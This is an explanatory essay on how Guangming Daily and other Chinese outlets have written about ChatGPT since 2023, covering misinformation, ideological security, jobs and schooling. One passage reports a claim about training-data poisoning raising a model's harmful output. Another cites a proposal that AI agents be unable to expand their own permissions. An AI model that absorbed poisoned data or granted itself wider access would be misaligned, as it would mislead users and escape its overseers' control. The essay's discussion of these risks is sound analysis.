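# Guangming Daily's scholarly commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2023

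## The newspaper, its academic writers and the response to ChatGPT

Guangming Daily (光明日报) is a national Chinese newspaper that focuses on education, science and culture. The Chinese Communist Party owns it and uses it to address the country's educated elite. Academics read the paper and write for it. Some of their articles are about generative AI, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022.

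The China Democratic League, one of the minor parties that the Communist Party permits, founded Guangming Daily in Beijing on 16 June 1949. The Communist Party took over the paper in 1982 and in 1994 put it directly under its Central Publicity Department, which oversees propaganda and the press. Circulation fell from 1.5 million in 1987 to 800,000 in 1993 as independent publications flourished, and the editors responded by printing less politics and more culture and science. Observers now count it among the less political Party papers. It ranks just below the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Party's Central Committee.

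Guangming Daily is less political only in relative terms. A theoretical article in it can be a political move, though most surely are not. On 11 May 1978 the paper published Hu Fuming's "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth", which was on its face a piece of philosophy. The article also attacked the "Two Whatevers", the doctrine Mao's successor Hua Guofeng used to defend his position, and it helped Deng Xiaoping defeat him. Almost every major Chinese newspaper reprinted it.

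### Three terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned in data. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin (徐英瑾, 2023) gives an example in *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT*, a journal article on the limits of ChatGPT. After enough training, a system given 不但 ("not only") will predict 而且 ("but also"), although nobody has taught it grammar. Developers then fine-tune the model under supervision, build a reward model to score its answers, and use reinforcement learning to push it towards answers that score well.

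A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Xu Yingjin thinks the problem is fundamental. In his view, people can distinguish what they know from what they don't because they sort claims into true and false. A language model only imitates that distinction statistically, so he expects it to keep hallucinating.

### Finding the newspaper on its own website

Guangming Online (光明网, gmw.cn), the newspaper's website since 1998, publishes four kinds of text in nearly identical layouts: signed articles from the newspaper, the newspaper's interviews, the website's own content, and reposts from other outlets. To find what scholars have argued in Guangming Daily, readers need to tell these apart, mainly by the source line (来源) under each headline.

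In *勿让“AI赋能”变成“AI负能”* ("Don't let AI empowerment turn into AI harm"), the schoolteacher Shao Jun (邵君, 2026) describes a pupil whose suddenly perfect homework turned out to be copied from AI. The article's web page has unusually full attribution. Its source line is 光明网-《光明日报》, meaning that Guangming Online took the text from Guangming Daily, and it links to the digital print edition. The byline gives Shao's name and school, and the foot of the page gives the print reference, 17 November 2026, page 13. However, the "author" field in the page's code contains the name of the web editor, Ding Yubing, so anyone who harvests these pages automatically will credit the wrong person.

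Readers can tell a scholar's own article from an interview by the byline, since the source line names Guangming Daily for both. *AI时代，我们需要什么样的学术规范* (2026) ("What academic norms do we need in the age of AI?") is a feature that the newspaper's editors planned and introduced, with accounts from five working researchers. In the first, the physicist Cao Shuiyan of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics discusses who owns a research idea that a chatbot suggested. The byline calls her 讲述人 ("narrator") instead of 作者 ("author"), the term used for signed articles, although her account could pass for an essay.

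A text whose source line names only 光明网 (Guangming Online) belongs to the website, not the newspaper. The reporter Song Yajuan wrote Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) after a conference talk by Fang Binxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Fang discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools instead of only answering questions. He wanted agents to use tools without being able to expand their own permissions. A scholar's views can therefore appear on gmw.cn without having appeared in the newspaper.

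The website also has its own opinion writers. Guangming Online's unsigned commentary *知名作家承认用AI写作，也是追问文学本质的时刻* (2026) discusses the science fiction author Hao Jingfang, who had said that AI now played a large part in her fiction. Xia Yan's *书中惊现“需要我再微调部分语句吗”，相比AI更怕“复制粘贴”* (夏研, 2026) discusses a book printed with what looked like a chatbot's offer to polish the wording left in chapter 80. Xia's piece is signed, but its source line is 光明网-时评频道, the website's commentary channel, so a byline on gmw.cn doesn't by itself show that a writer is from outside the website.

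Reposts on Guangming Online are the easiest pieces to misattribute to Guangming Daily. On the morning of 2 July 2026, the site posted two signed pieces about universities and generative AI, 27 minutes apart. *高校生成式人工智能治理的国际经验* (Guo Weiqi 郭玮琪, 2026) surveys university rules abroad, and its source line names Guangming Daily. *AI是科研“副驾驶”人类必须紧握方向盘* (Qu Zhou 瞿周, 2026) discusses a Shanghai journal's experiment with papers that list an AI as first author. Invented references were a common fault in the 724 submissions. The source line for Qu's piece names Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), so the piece is not evidence of what Guangming Daily prints.

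Some reposts have passed through more outlets. CCTV News's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), in which a cyberspace official lists the risks of AI, credits the state broadcaster's app in its source line, but that line links to the China News Service's site.

University reprints are not much help with the early period. The Institute of Higher Education at Hunan University of Technology and Business (2023) collected 26 pieces on ChatGPT in a special issue of *高教资讯*. The compilers credit a few to newspapers such as Wenhui Bao and China Science Daily. For many others they give only the writer's name and university, so it is unclear where those pieces were first published.

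### The size of the response

Chinese state media were publishing experts' views on ChatGPT within about ten weeks of its release. China Daily's *Is ChatGPT a high-tech breakthrough?*, published on 9 February 2023, presented the views of three experts, one under a heading that described the chatbot as progress, not a revolution. It is unknown when Guangming Daily published its first article on ChatGPT, or how many articles it published on the subject each month in December 2022 and in 2023.

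Wuhan University Library (2024) searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of scholarly papers, for work on AI-generated content. The number of papers barely changed from 2019 to 2022, then rose more than ninefold, from 335 in 2022 to 3,188 in 2023. The librarians tentatively attributed this rise to ChatGPT. Their count covers journal and conference papers but not newspapers. A similar rise in Guangming Daily in 2023 seems likely, because the newspaper draws its contributors from the same universities and newspapers publish faster than journals, but these figures can't show how large it was.

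The articles that can be securely tied to Guangming Daily by date and source line come from the second half of 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, so they are poor evidence of first reactions. Guo, for instance, treats New York City's early 2023 ban on ChatGPT in schools as a past example of how institutions behaved before they got used to the chatbot.

Much of this writing appeared in two places in the newspaper. One is a column called 《AI时代的学术之问》 ("Academic questions in the age of AI"). The editors opened it on 21 July 2026, shortly after the newspaper's three reports on the software universities use to estimate how much of a graduation thesis AI wrote drew a strong response. They invited scholars to speak freely about where the boundaries of scholarship lie once machines can generate text. Xu Chuan (徐川, 2026) wrote the first instalment, *为人工智能划界 为社科研究赋能* ("Drawing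 boundaries for AI, empowering social research"). In September, Zhao Zhao (赵钊, 2026) contributed *强化工科生使用AI的边界感*, on engineering students.

The other is the theory page (理论版), which ran a series on whether AI can produce knowledge. Yang Jianghua (杨江华, 2026) replied in November with *人工智能在知识生产中的作用与边界* ("The role and limits of AI in knowledge production").

| Date (2026) | Author | Post | Subject |
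|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Guo Weiqi | Lecturer in foreign languages, Renmin University of China | University rules on AI abroad |
| 21 July | Xu Chuan | Professor and deputy Party secretary, Nanjing University of Science and Technology | AI in the humanities and social sciences |
| 15 September | Zhao Zhao | Head of professional master's education, School of Economics and Management, Hebei University of Technology | Engineering students' use of AI |
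| 13 November | Yang Jianghua | Professor and director of a digital society research centre, Xi'an Jiaotong University | Whether AI produces knowledge |
| 17 November | Shao Jun | Teacher, Cuizhu Foreign Languages Experimental School, Shenzhen | Schoolchildren's dependence on AI |

None of the five writers appears twice, so there is no sign here of a circle of regular contributors. No byline places any of them in computer science. Xu and Zhao help run the institutions whose rules are under discussion, and Xu also holds a Party office. Most of the five have to decide what students may do with the software, and their articles reflect that responsibility.

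### Agreement in a Party newspaper

The contributors agree on a good deal. Xu would use AI for literature searches and diagrams but leave thinking and deciding to people. Zhao tells engineering students to treat AI as an assistant (助手) and never as a stand-in (替身). Shao has teachers mark in their lesson plans which minutes of a class use AI and which do not. Their vocabulary is also similar, with a word for "boundary" appearing in the titles of Xu's, Zhao's and Yang's articles and in the title of the series that includes the five researchers' accounts.

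The agreement among these articles doesn't show that Chinese scholars agree to the same degree. Editors who answer to the Central Publicity Department choose the topics, invite the writers and decide what runs, and the writers know whom they are writing for. A scholar who rejected the whole framing might never submit an article, or might submit one and hear nothing, and readers of the newspaper would not know. Some of the editors' influence is visible in the researchers' accounts. The editors picked five people from different laboratories, who describe different difficulties. In their introduction, the editors find in these accounts "a common hope" for new academic norms, which may well be a fair summary.

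According to Yang, contributors to the newspaper's theory page disagreed about whether AI can produce knowledge, and he thinks both sides were wrong to treat knowledge as one thing. He classifies it as established or new, and as everyday or professional. Newton's laws, for example, are established professional knowledge, while a new way of running a neighbourhood meeting becomes new everyday knowledge once residents have tried it and found that it works. In his view, AI can reorganise established knowledge, but anything new it generates becomes knowledge only after people have tested and accepted it.

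This argument has real opponents, and his article ran under the label 学术争鸣 ("scholarly debate"), but it is also fairly safe. A lively dispute about epistemology is weak evidence that the same page would carry both sides of a dispute about, say, political controls on what a chatbot may answer.

Party ownership does not impose a single tone either. The Guangming Online commentator was relaxed about novelists using AI, arguing that readers will buy a book if AI makes it better and that authors who want to refuse the technology can continue to do so. The newspaper's five contributors are all less relaxed. The printed articles show which positions a Party newspaper for intellectuals was willing to publish under a scholar's name, but not how many scholars held them.

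The People's Daily made larger claims for the technology in 2023. *Chinese state media drums up support for country's AI development initiatives*, Jiang's article in the South China Morning Post, describes a People's Daily op-ed which predicted that generative AI would become essential at work and in daily life, stimulate growth and drive a new industrial revolution. The op-ed also praised China's research capabilities, from theory to hardware. Jiang linked the enthusiasm to an economy burdened by debt, a slow recovery from the pandemic and an ageing population, and noted that state media continued to warn of risks and the need for regulation.

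Xu Chuan's article makes the same two arguments. He writes that controversy has never stopped a new technology from spreading, so scholars should adapt to this one in a positive spirit, but he also says they should not let it in without limits. The two newspapers differ mostly in the scale of their concerns. The People's Daily was concerned with the national economy, while Guangming Daily's contributors worry about the thesis, the literature review and the forty-minute lesson. This partly reflects the division of labour between the Party's main organ and its paper for academics. Timing may also have played a part, since by 2026 teachers like Shao had seen the technology used in their pupils' homework.

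## False information and ideological security

*“人工智能污染”来袭，如何应对* ("AI pollution is here: how should we respond?"), an interview printed in Guangming Daily on 15 October 2026, discusses worries that generative AI spreads falsehoods and the wrong politics. Two reporters questioned Meng Lu (孟陆) of Wuhan University, Li Shaobo (李少波) of the Southern University of Science and Technology and Peng Chenming (彭晨明) of the University of International Business and Economics, who all work in business or management schools.

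Meng sorted the pollution into five types: plausible content that contradicts the facts, spam, copyright infringement, automated fraud and "ideological deviation" (意识形态偏差). The last type means answers that misrepresent China's history, values or national conditions. It falls under what Chinese officials call ideological security (意识形态安全), the protection of the Party's guiding ideas and values against erosion or challenge.

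False information and threats to ideological security are different complaints, since a fake report of a flood need not be political and an accurate account of a politically sensitive event can be an ideological problem for the Party. Meng blurs the difference by putting answers that contradict historical fact in the same category as answers that don't fit mainstream values (主流价值观).

### Cheap and convincing falsehoods

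Li first argues that the supply of rumours used to be limited because a person had to write, or at least copy, each one. Large language models remove that limit. Their fabrications are also harder to spot because they are grammatical and consistent, and sometimes cite nonexistent papers. Li is referring partly to hallucinations, while Meng adds deliberate fakes, such as invented news events and doctored video.

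Falsehoods can also enter a model through its training data, and Li describes two ways this happens. One is data poisoning, in which somebody deliberately plants false text. Li says research has found an 11.2% increase in harmful output when false text makes up only 0.01% of the training data. Li doesn't name the study or the model, or explain what counted as harmful. If the model seldom gave harmful answers to begin with, they would still be rare after an 11.2% increase.

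Training data can also degrade without sabotage. Models write text, people post it, and developers collect it to train the next model. Models reproduce common patterns better than rare ones, so each round loses some of the rare information, and eventually the output drifts from the original data. Researchers call this model collapse. Li says it happens if nobody filters the material, and a China Youth Daily commentary that Guangming Online reposted in September 2026 attaches much the same condition. The risk therefore depends heavily on how well developers filter, but Li offers no evidence on that when making the argument.

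A People's Daily commentary reposted on Guangming Online gives a small example of bad data leading to a bad answer. Hu Chengzhong, a writer from Hubei, wrote an essay called *家徽* ("Family emblem"), which circulated under the name of the much more famous novelist Yu Hua. Yu repeatedly denied writing it, but the false attribution still got into question banks for the senior high school entrance exam in some places, and AI picked it up as the "standard answer".

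Peng extends the argument to public opinion. After an emergency, AI can quickly fill search results and trending lists with reports, comments and pictures, some real and some not. Newsrooms that pay for checking and reporting can't recover the cost, so they gradually turn to publishing more and using emotive headlines. Readers who can no longer tell whether a picture is real begin to doubt everything by default. This is a sensible economic argument, but Peng supports it with no traffic figures, newsroom accounts or surveys of trust. Peng mentions a 2024 governance report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology only as a publication that discusses such risks.

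Officials and other newspapers provide better evidence of how much false information there is. In the second stage of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the national internet regulator removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts, according to China Youth Daily. That total includes impersonation and other violations, and it depends on the regulator's effort as well as the number of violations. A Xinhua Daily Telegraph commentary describes a supply chain in which some firms sell plug-ins that strip watermarks or imitate voices, and teams use them to produce stories. The money comes from shares of advertising revenue, extortion and fees for retracting the rumours. According to the commentary, some operators produce several thousand false items a day.

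### The Pingliang train crash

*Taming AI to the benefit of humans* (2023), an opinion piece from Asia News Network, describes an early case involving ChatGPT in Gansu province, north-western China. On 25 April 2023, internet police in the city of Pingliang came across an article reporting that nine people had died in a train collision that morning. They investigated and found that the story was false. Their case was against a man named Hong, who, according to the piece, used ChatGPT and other AI products to produce fake news in bulk for profit. Hong allegedly used the tools to find previously popular news stories and edit them into new ones, which made the results look authentic.

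The piece appeared less than four weeks after police found the article. It calls Hong the perpetrator but mentions no trial or verdict, so his guilt is an allegation here.

If the account is right, the false report of a train crash came from Hong, not from a ChatGPT hallucination or poisoned training data. Hong supplied the old stories and the intention, and used ChatGPT to produce fluent prose quickly. The case therefore supports Li's point about labour quite well. It is much weaker evidence about public opinion, because the opinion piece includes no information on how many people read the article, whether they believed it or what they did next.

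An early test by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the credibility of news sites, measured how readily ChatGPT would write falsehoods on request. He Hui'an (何蕙安) describes the test in *NewsGuarad團隊發布測試報告*, an article for the Taiwan FactCheck Center. From its database of 1,131 false narratives, NewsGuard chose 100 that had appeared before 2022. It asked ChatGPT to write them up in various styles, such as that of a conspiracy theorist or a particular news outlet, and ChatGPT produced 80 of them. Because the testers asked directly for known falsehoods, the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT misled people who asked ordinary questions. It is also weak evidence about the models of 2026.

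More recent police cases closely resemble the one in Pingliang. On 24 November 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published ten cases from that year in which people had used AI tools to make and spread rumours. One man posted a fake video of tourists fleeing as the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsed. Another person invented an exam candidate who expected 715 points but got 299 because somebody had swapped the papers. Police took criminal measures against the suspects in three cases and imposed administrative penalties in the other seven. The ministry says the motive in nine cases was attention, followers or sales. In the tenth, an angry fan forged a performer's social media post.

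The ministry chose these cases to deter others, so they are not a representative sample of false information online. Still, none of them is about an honest user misled by a chatbot, and the ministry doesn't name the tools or say whether they were foreign. Judging by these cases, the falsehoods that concern the police come mainly from people seeking online traffic.

### Foreign values in the training data

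The political worry concerns models that work as their makers intended. Jiang Yong (江勇), a lecturer at Nanjing Normal University's school of Marxism, expressed a fairly restrained version of it in Guangming Daily on 11 September 2026, in *人工智能治理的伦理意蕴* ("The ethical meaning of AI governance"). Jiang argues that a tool has no purposes of its own, but that people's values enter through its design and use. Jiang therefore concludes that AI should not erode the world's cultural diversity and that nobody should practise "value hegemony" (价值霸权) in the name of technical standards. The article names no country, company or model, and cites Marx and Xi Jinping for support rather than tests of any software.

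Meng more bluntly attributes ideological deviation mainly to foreign models, whose answers show tendencies towards "historical nihilism" (历史虚无主义), the Party's term for accounts of the past that reject its verdicts. Meng says such answers appear when people use AI for popular science, academic questions or educational advice, and gradually mislead the public, especially the young.

Neither Jiang nor Meng explains in detail how values would pass from training text into a chatbot's answers. Two other pieces on Guangming Online go into more detail, although neither can be counted as Guangming Daily's own. Zhang Yichun (张宜春), who heads the digital art department of a Chinese institute for art and technology, wrote one for Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains officials. The other appeared under the name Xing Si (行思) in July 2026. Its source line names Guangming Online,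 but the link leads to a different newspaper.

Zhang begins by noting that the leading models still learn mostly from English-language internet text, and thinks they absorb its assumptions, ways of telling a story and standards of beauty. One of Zhang's examples is the translation of 龙 as "dragon", since the Chinese creature is auspicious and the European one is usually a monster to be killed. Researchers can measure the language of the training data, but Zhang gives no percentages. Zhang's examples are also more about culture than politics, and a model could mistranslate 龙 without being biased about how China should be governed.

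The next factor is the design of the model and the feedback it receives. Xing Si compares training on huge amounts of raw text to a child reading the classics, supervised fine-tuning to a teacher's lessons, and reinforcement learning from human feedback to the patient advice of elders. Elders pass on their own values, and a company that hires the people who judge a model's answers, and writes their instructions, likewise has a good deal of influence over what the model will say. Xing Si doesn't show that any particular company has used this influence to promote Western politics, and describes English-based models as flattening other cultures inadvertently.

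The argument depends on the model's answers influencing people's opinions. Zhang observes that ordinary people now ask AI before they open a book, which makes models the "knowledge authority" of a new generation. If that's right, a consistent slant could matter even if each answer seemed harmless. But Meng quotes no answer from a foreign model and cites no survey of young people before and after using one. Meng also doesn't say how many people in China use foreign models, though the size of the danger depends on that number.

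Scholars writing outside the newspaper have made the political case more combatively than Jiang. The abstract of *ChatGPT等生成式人工智能诱发意识形态风险的机制、逻辑与治理*, a journal article on how ChatGPT and similar systems create ideological risk, traces the risk through much the same stages, in which it comes from the data, grows worse in the algorithms and spills over from the models. The abstract attributes the risk to the logic of capital and recommends breaking through the encirclement of "digital imperialism" (数字帝国主义).

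In *ChatGPT as a security threat*, the international relations scholar Jinghan Zeng (2025) argues that the Chinese state had such fears from the beginning. According to Zeng, ChatGPT's success made China worry about falling behind the United States, and about ideological security and regime security (the safety of the Party's rule). China responded with measures to regulate generative AI and maintain domestic stability while it developed its own technology. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed the United States. Zeng treats this as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to feel safer make the other feel less safe.

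Meng and Jiang write about young people, historical truth and the diversity of civilisations, and don't say that ChatGPT could endanger the Party's hold on power. This omission is compatible with Zeng's argument, since a Party newspaper is an unlikely place to discuss the regime's vulnerability. But their articles date from 2026, so we can't use them to determine whether regime security was what worried officials when ChatGPT first appeared.

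### AI in the service of cultural security

Guangming Daily has also presented AI as a way to protect Chinese culture, according to Chinascope's English summary, *Guangming Daily: The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Security Governance*. The summary dates the original article to 23 June 2024 but doesn't give its author or Chinese title. It links to Guangming Online's theory channel, which also carries reposts such as Zhang's, so the attribution to the newspaper relies on Chinascope.

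The 2024 article is about national cultural security, a term that overlaps with ideological security. It argues that because AI can combine many kinds of data and analyse them in real time, it can gather material from social media and other sources, follow how cultural content spreads and identify risks early. It reports that by the end of 2023, Chinese AI systems could monitor and analyse about 100,000 pieces of sensitive information related to cultural security every day, and that about 80% received timely processing.

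That leaves roughly 20,000 a day that didn't. The summary also omits who compiled the figures, what counted as sensitive information and how often the systems flagged harmless material. The figures describe the capacity of a monitoring system and are not evidence that Chinese culture became any safer.

The article adds that AI makes it easier to spread culture, which is the closest the newspaper comes to the view that AI should serve the Party's message. Li Chunyan went considerably further in Study Times. Cai's *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’* reports that Li urged propaganda officials to pay more attention to what ChatGPT and similar applications produce. Li expected AI-generated content to change international communication profoundly and wanted China to use it to improve its image and its influence over public debate abroad. Li also called for Chinese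 media to scrutinise content more closely, because AI-generated text has "value defects".

Li Chunyan and Meng could agree that AI output carries unwelcome values. Meng treats this as a kind of pollution to clean up, while Li Chunyan treats it as a defect to correct as part of adopting the technology. Zhang, writing in the same newspaper as Li Chunyan, wants models to understand Chinese culture properly and Chinese culture to take part in international exchange instead of circulating in a closed system.

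### Whether Chinese models would help

If the main danger is unreliability, a model's nationality should make little difference. The Asia News Network writer asked ChatGPT's underlying technology and Baidu's Chinese chatbot, Wenxin Yiyan, for particular poems by famous ancient poets, and reports that they made up poems and kept giving wrong answers after being corrected. This was one person's informal trial in 2023, but it fits Xu Yingjin's view that hallucination comes from the way language models work. Hong could also plausibly do his editing with a Chinese model.

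If the main danger is foreign political influence, domestic models look more attractive, since Chinese companies can choose the data and the people who judge the answers. In a September 2026 talk for Guangming Online's theory series, Lu Di (卢迪), a researcher at the Communication University of China, reports approvingly that organisations in Anhui province build norms, standards and mainstream values into products throughout development. Meng is less sure that a Chinese developer is enough, saying that some domestic models may also produce statements that conflict with mainstream values because of bias in their training data.

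Meng's remedy for bias therefore seems to be closer agreement with mainstream values. This is hard to reconcile with the views of several other writers. Zhang says that AI has never been neutral about values, Xing Si says much the same of technology in general, and Jiang says that every tool's design reflects people's choices. If they are right, a Chinese model has a slant as well. Zhang more or less accepts this, and hopes to give models a Chinese sensibility, including the Confucian ideal of gentleness and sincerity (温柔敦厚). The writers would call that a correction, but someone who doesn't share the Party's view of history could reasonably say that it replaces one slant with another.

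Researchers could test part of this by asking Chinese and foreign models the same political questions, in Chinese and in English, and counting refusals, factual errors and one-sided answers separately. Meng cites no such comparison to support the claim that foreign models are the main source of the problem. The results would depend heavily on the standard used to judge the answers. If the standard were agreement with mainstream values, a model trained to express those values would almost automatically do well, even where it got the facts wrong.

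## Employment and education

On 17 November 2026, Guangming Daily printed both Shao Jun's article about homework copied from AI and a hopeful piece about graduates who had learned to use the same technology. Zhou Shixiang (周世祥, 2026) wrote the second piece, *课堂连着产线 所学对接所需* ("Linking the classroom to the production line"), as a reporter, so it isn't a scholar's signed article, but some of Zhou's interviewees work or trained at universities. The detailed articles arguing that AI is destroying office jobs come from other newspapers, though Guangming Online reposted one of them.

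### New posts and lost ones

Zhu Derong (朱德荣), dean of intelligent manufacturing at the Luoyang Institute of Science and Technology, told Zhou that manufacturers had moved from demonstrating AI to needing it in production. Zhu's colleagues visited makers of bearings and industrial robots and found that these companies wanted graduates who understood machinery and could also program in Python and use machine vision. Li Yang (李洋), who researches industry for a Qingdao consultancy, listed new jobs, including engineers who fine-tune large language models, data labellers and AI agent developers. The main remedy here is for universities to teach what employers need.

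Zhou also cites a recruitment think tank that counted 47.3% more new AI posts for graduates in the first five months of 2026 than a year earlier. It also found that the share of new posts involving AI rose from 26.41% in 2025 to 37.56% in 2026. If both figures cover the same vacancies, the total number of new posts rose by only about 4%, and posts without AI fell by about 12%. Some of the growth in AI posts may come from old jobs with AI added to the description.

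In *拓展人工智能就业新空间* ("Opening new space for AI employment"), a Study Times article, Pu Songtao (蒲松涛, 2026), who studies future industries at a Chinese research institute, explains where new jobs might come from. Companies that build models create new occupations, such as prompt engineer, but each hires few people. Suppliers of data, chips and maintenance need many more, and some of their workers can start after a short course. Pu expects the widest effect in existing industries, where people could retrain briefly and move to an upgraded post without changing industry. This is the most reassuring part of the argument, but short courses only help if employers then hire the people who take them.

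Economic Daily's *全球就业格局加快重塑* (2026) ("The global employment landscape is changing faster"), which Guangming Online reposted, argues that AI is displacing standardised knowledge work, whereas earlier automation mostly affected manual workers. It says language models and agents now do basic accounting, junior legal drafting, translation and simple programming. It adds that jobs requiring complex judgement or empathy are hard to replace, and that jobs for people who are good at working with AI are growing. The article considers slowing the technology neither desirable nor possible, and recommends lifelong training, with Singapore's free or heavily subsidised short courses as one model.

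In *AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”*, a commentary on stabilising employment for Science and Technology Daily, Yuan Zhenshan (袁蓁杉, 2026) cites more alarming numbers from a Tsinghua University report, which puts the AI "replacement rate" at 92% for legal document assistants, 87% for junior programmers and 85% for basic market analysts. Yuan doesn't explain what the rate measures. If it is the share of tasks AI can do, a rate of 87% doesn't mean that 87% of junior programmers will lose their jobs.

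Some of the disagreement comes from selective quotation. Yuan reports a World Economic Forum forecast that AI will replace about 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030. Li Junqiang (李君强, 2026), answering a reader's question in the People's Daily (*人工智能蓬勃发展，会提供哪些就业机会*), attributes the same 92 million losses to AI and other factors, and adds that the forecast includes 170 million new jobs.

### Who pays for the adjustment

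In October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidance on making AI's growth friendlier to employment. Xiao Chunfang (肖春芳, 2026) discusses it in *让技术进步的脚步与“人”同频* ("Keeping technological progress in step with people"), a commentary for Guangming Online. The guidance encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), in which they would warn workers in advance and help them move to other posts. It also calls for caution about how far and how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI, with priority given to dangerous jobs and those short of workers.

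The buffer period is voluntary, and Xiao doesn't say who would pay workers during it or what would happen to those who didn't find a new position. Neither Xiao nor Li Junqiang discusses unemployment insurance. Xiao wants companies to base retraining on real vacancies and local governments to plan for new skills. Li agrees that public training has to adapt, but mostly advises readers to work out which parts of their own jobs AI could speed up.

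Yuan is more specific about who is vulnerable, naming new graduates in routine office jobs and older factory workers with a single skill. Zhang Yongxue (张咏雪, 2024) found in *从自动化技术到生成式人工智能*, a study of automation and skills, that earlier automation mainly affected industry, while language models mainly affect services, and especially women, young people and professionals. A retraining policy designed for factory closures could easily miss many of these workers.

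### Evidence from job advertisements

The special issue from Hunan University of Technology and Business is a useful guide to the predictions of 2023, although it credits none of the relevant essays to Guangming Daily. Wang Feng (王烽) of the China National Academy of Educational Sciences wrote that ChatGPT affected every job connected with knowledge services, and that AI would inevitably displace people from more and more jobs. Jing Tingting (井婷婷) and two co-authors expected fewer editors, translators and customer service staff but no wave of unemployment. They thought that ChatGPT suited simple, mechanical and repetitive tasks, and that AI would create jobs such as AI trainer.

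In *生成式人工智能与企业劳动力需求结构分化* ("Generative AI and the divergence in firms' demand for labour"), He Qin and Li Xinyue (何勤、李鑫悦, 2026), of Capital University of Economics and Business in Beijing, test generative AI's effect on hiring in China. They use data from Chinese online recruitment platforms for 2022 and 2023 and treat ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment. Their generalised difference-in-differences model compares changes in hiring before and after the release across occupations with different exposure to the technology, so a slump that hit all occupations equally would not count as an effect of AI.

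He and Li found that hiring shrank considerably more in routine occupations than in non-routine ones. The effect was concentrated in routine office work and in jobs that analyse and process information, which they class as non-routine. It was stronger for posts that required no experience, and in private firms and traditional industries. Wages and competition for jobs both rose, and rose more in non-routine occupations. They attribute the pattern to AI making existing tasks more efficient and creating new ones.

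These results support Wang Feng's prediction about knowledge work and, to some extent, Jing's prediction of new work. They count against the idea that only simple, mechanical tasks were exposed to AI. They leave open the question of mass unemployment, because a company can stop advertising jobs without dismissing anyone.

There are also reasons to doubt that ChatGPT caused all of this. Li Enhan (李恩汉), an economist in Shenzhen, pointed out in 2023 that people couldn't reach ChatGPT's website through China's domestic networks or register with a mainland phone number. Its release is therefore an odd starting point for measuring its effect on Chinese companies, though they may have used other tools or changed their plans in anticipation. China also began to dismantle its zero-Covid controls within weeks of the release, and reopening probably didn't affect office clerks and restaurant cooks equally.

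Similar results from the United States make the finding more credible. In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper, Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) studied American job advertisements before and after ChatGPT's release. Demand fell by an average of 12% in occupations that scored above the median for replaceability by AI. The effect grew from 6% in the first year to 18% in the third, and reached 40% in administrative support. If China followed a similar path, data that stop in 2023 cover only the early part of the effect.

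Early evidence on programmers was more reassuring. In *生成式人工智能技术如何影响专业型工作?* ("How does generative AI affect professional work?"), Ma Yefeng, Chen Nan and Cui Xuebin (2024) found that AI mostly made software developers more efficient and was still far from replacing them on a large scale. It performed worst on work involving cloud computing and machine learning. But these were early tools, and AI has improved far too much since then for the findings to settle the question in 2026.

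### Cheating and independent thought

Zhao Zhao's rule against using AI as a stand-in is meant to protect students' own thinking. In a 2023 essay that the Hunan compilers credit to the Chinese Social Sciences newspaper (中国社会科学报), Zhou Feng (周丰), a philosopher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, described what students might lose. Zhou Feng thinks people develop an intuition for a problem through the gaps and jumps in their reasoning as they work on it. ChatGPT's smooth answer removes that stage. Beginners lose the most, because searching for and sifting material is one of the first things a scholar learns.

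Zhou Feng anticipates the reply that people have always used tools, and answers that a cup makes drinking easier without changing it, whereas ChatGPT may change what we are about to consume. Zhou Feng still thinks students can safely use ChatGPT much like a dictionary if its answer is only one step in their own work, but says they become lazy if they hand in that answer as the finished work.

Academic honesty was a more immediate worry. Chu Shuting (储舒婷), a reporter for Wenhui Bao, cited a survey in which 89% of American university students admitted using ChatGPT for homework. Chu doesn't say who ran the survey or how they chose the students, and ChatGPT had been out for only a little over two months, so the figure is somewhat doubtful.

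Other scholars thought ChatGPT had exposed bad teaching. Wang Feng compared it to a star pupil that, with a few upgrades, could beat everyone by current exam standards and make the fierce competition for marks look like a joke. Zhao Xing (赵星), then at East China Normal University, asked why an AI answer with nothing new in it could pass an assessment so easily, and whether the assessment was at fault. Zhang Li (张立) of Shandong University was harsher, writing that some lecturers only teach students to assemble papers out of other papers, and that no employer will want such graduates when AI does this better, faster and more cheaply.

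These critics also saw a use for ChatGPT in individual learning. Jiao Jianli (焦建利) of South China Normal University hoped that a personal learning companion would make it possible to teach each pupil according to ability (因材施教), an old Chinese ideal that is hard to practise in a large class. Wang Feng was more cautious, saying that a chatbot can make learning facts more efficient but can't replace practical experience or dealing with other people.

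### One course paper, two approaches

A student assigned a paper summarising research on rural schools can now get a fluent draft in minutes, possibly with some hallucinated references.

A lecturer concerned mainly with honesty might keep the assignment and supervise it more closely. Wang Youmei (王佑镁) of Wenzhou University recommended clear rules, regular progress checks, required drafts and better detection software. The mark would still depend on the summary, but the lecturer would have some evidence that the student wrote it. The lecturer would also have to act partly as an inspector and read several versions of every paper.

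Yang Xiaozhe (杨晓哲) of East China Normal University thought bans were futile and planned to make using ChatGPT a classroom task. A lecturer who blames the assignment would change it, perhaps by having students generate the summary together, look for its mistakes, and then visit a school or interview parents. This would fit Zhang Li's argument that AI can't replace people who gather first-hand information. Most of the marks would go to the new material and the student's judgement of the summary.

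In a small trial, Han Yunbo (韩云波) of Southwest University asked graduate students to write course papers with ChatGPT. Han found it quite suitable for papers that organised existing knowledge, but put its suitability for papers that needed original ideas at no more than 20%. Han therefore wanted universities to judge people by representative works and to look for what was new in them. The essay doesn't include the number of students or how Han calculated the 20%. Current models are also much better at original work, so requiring originality would probably not be enough to keep AI out of course papers.

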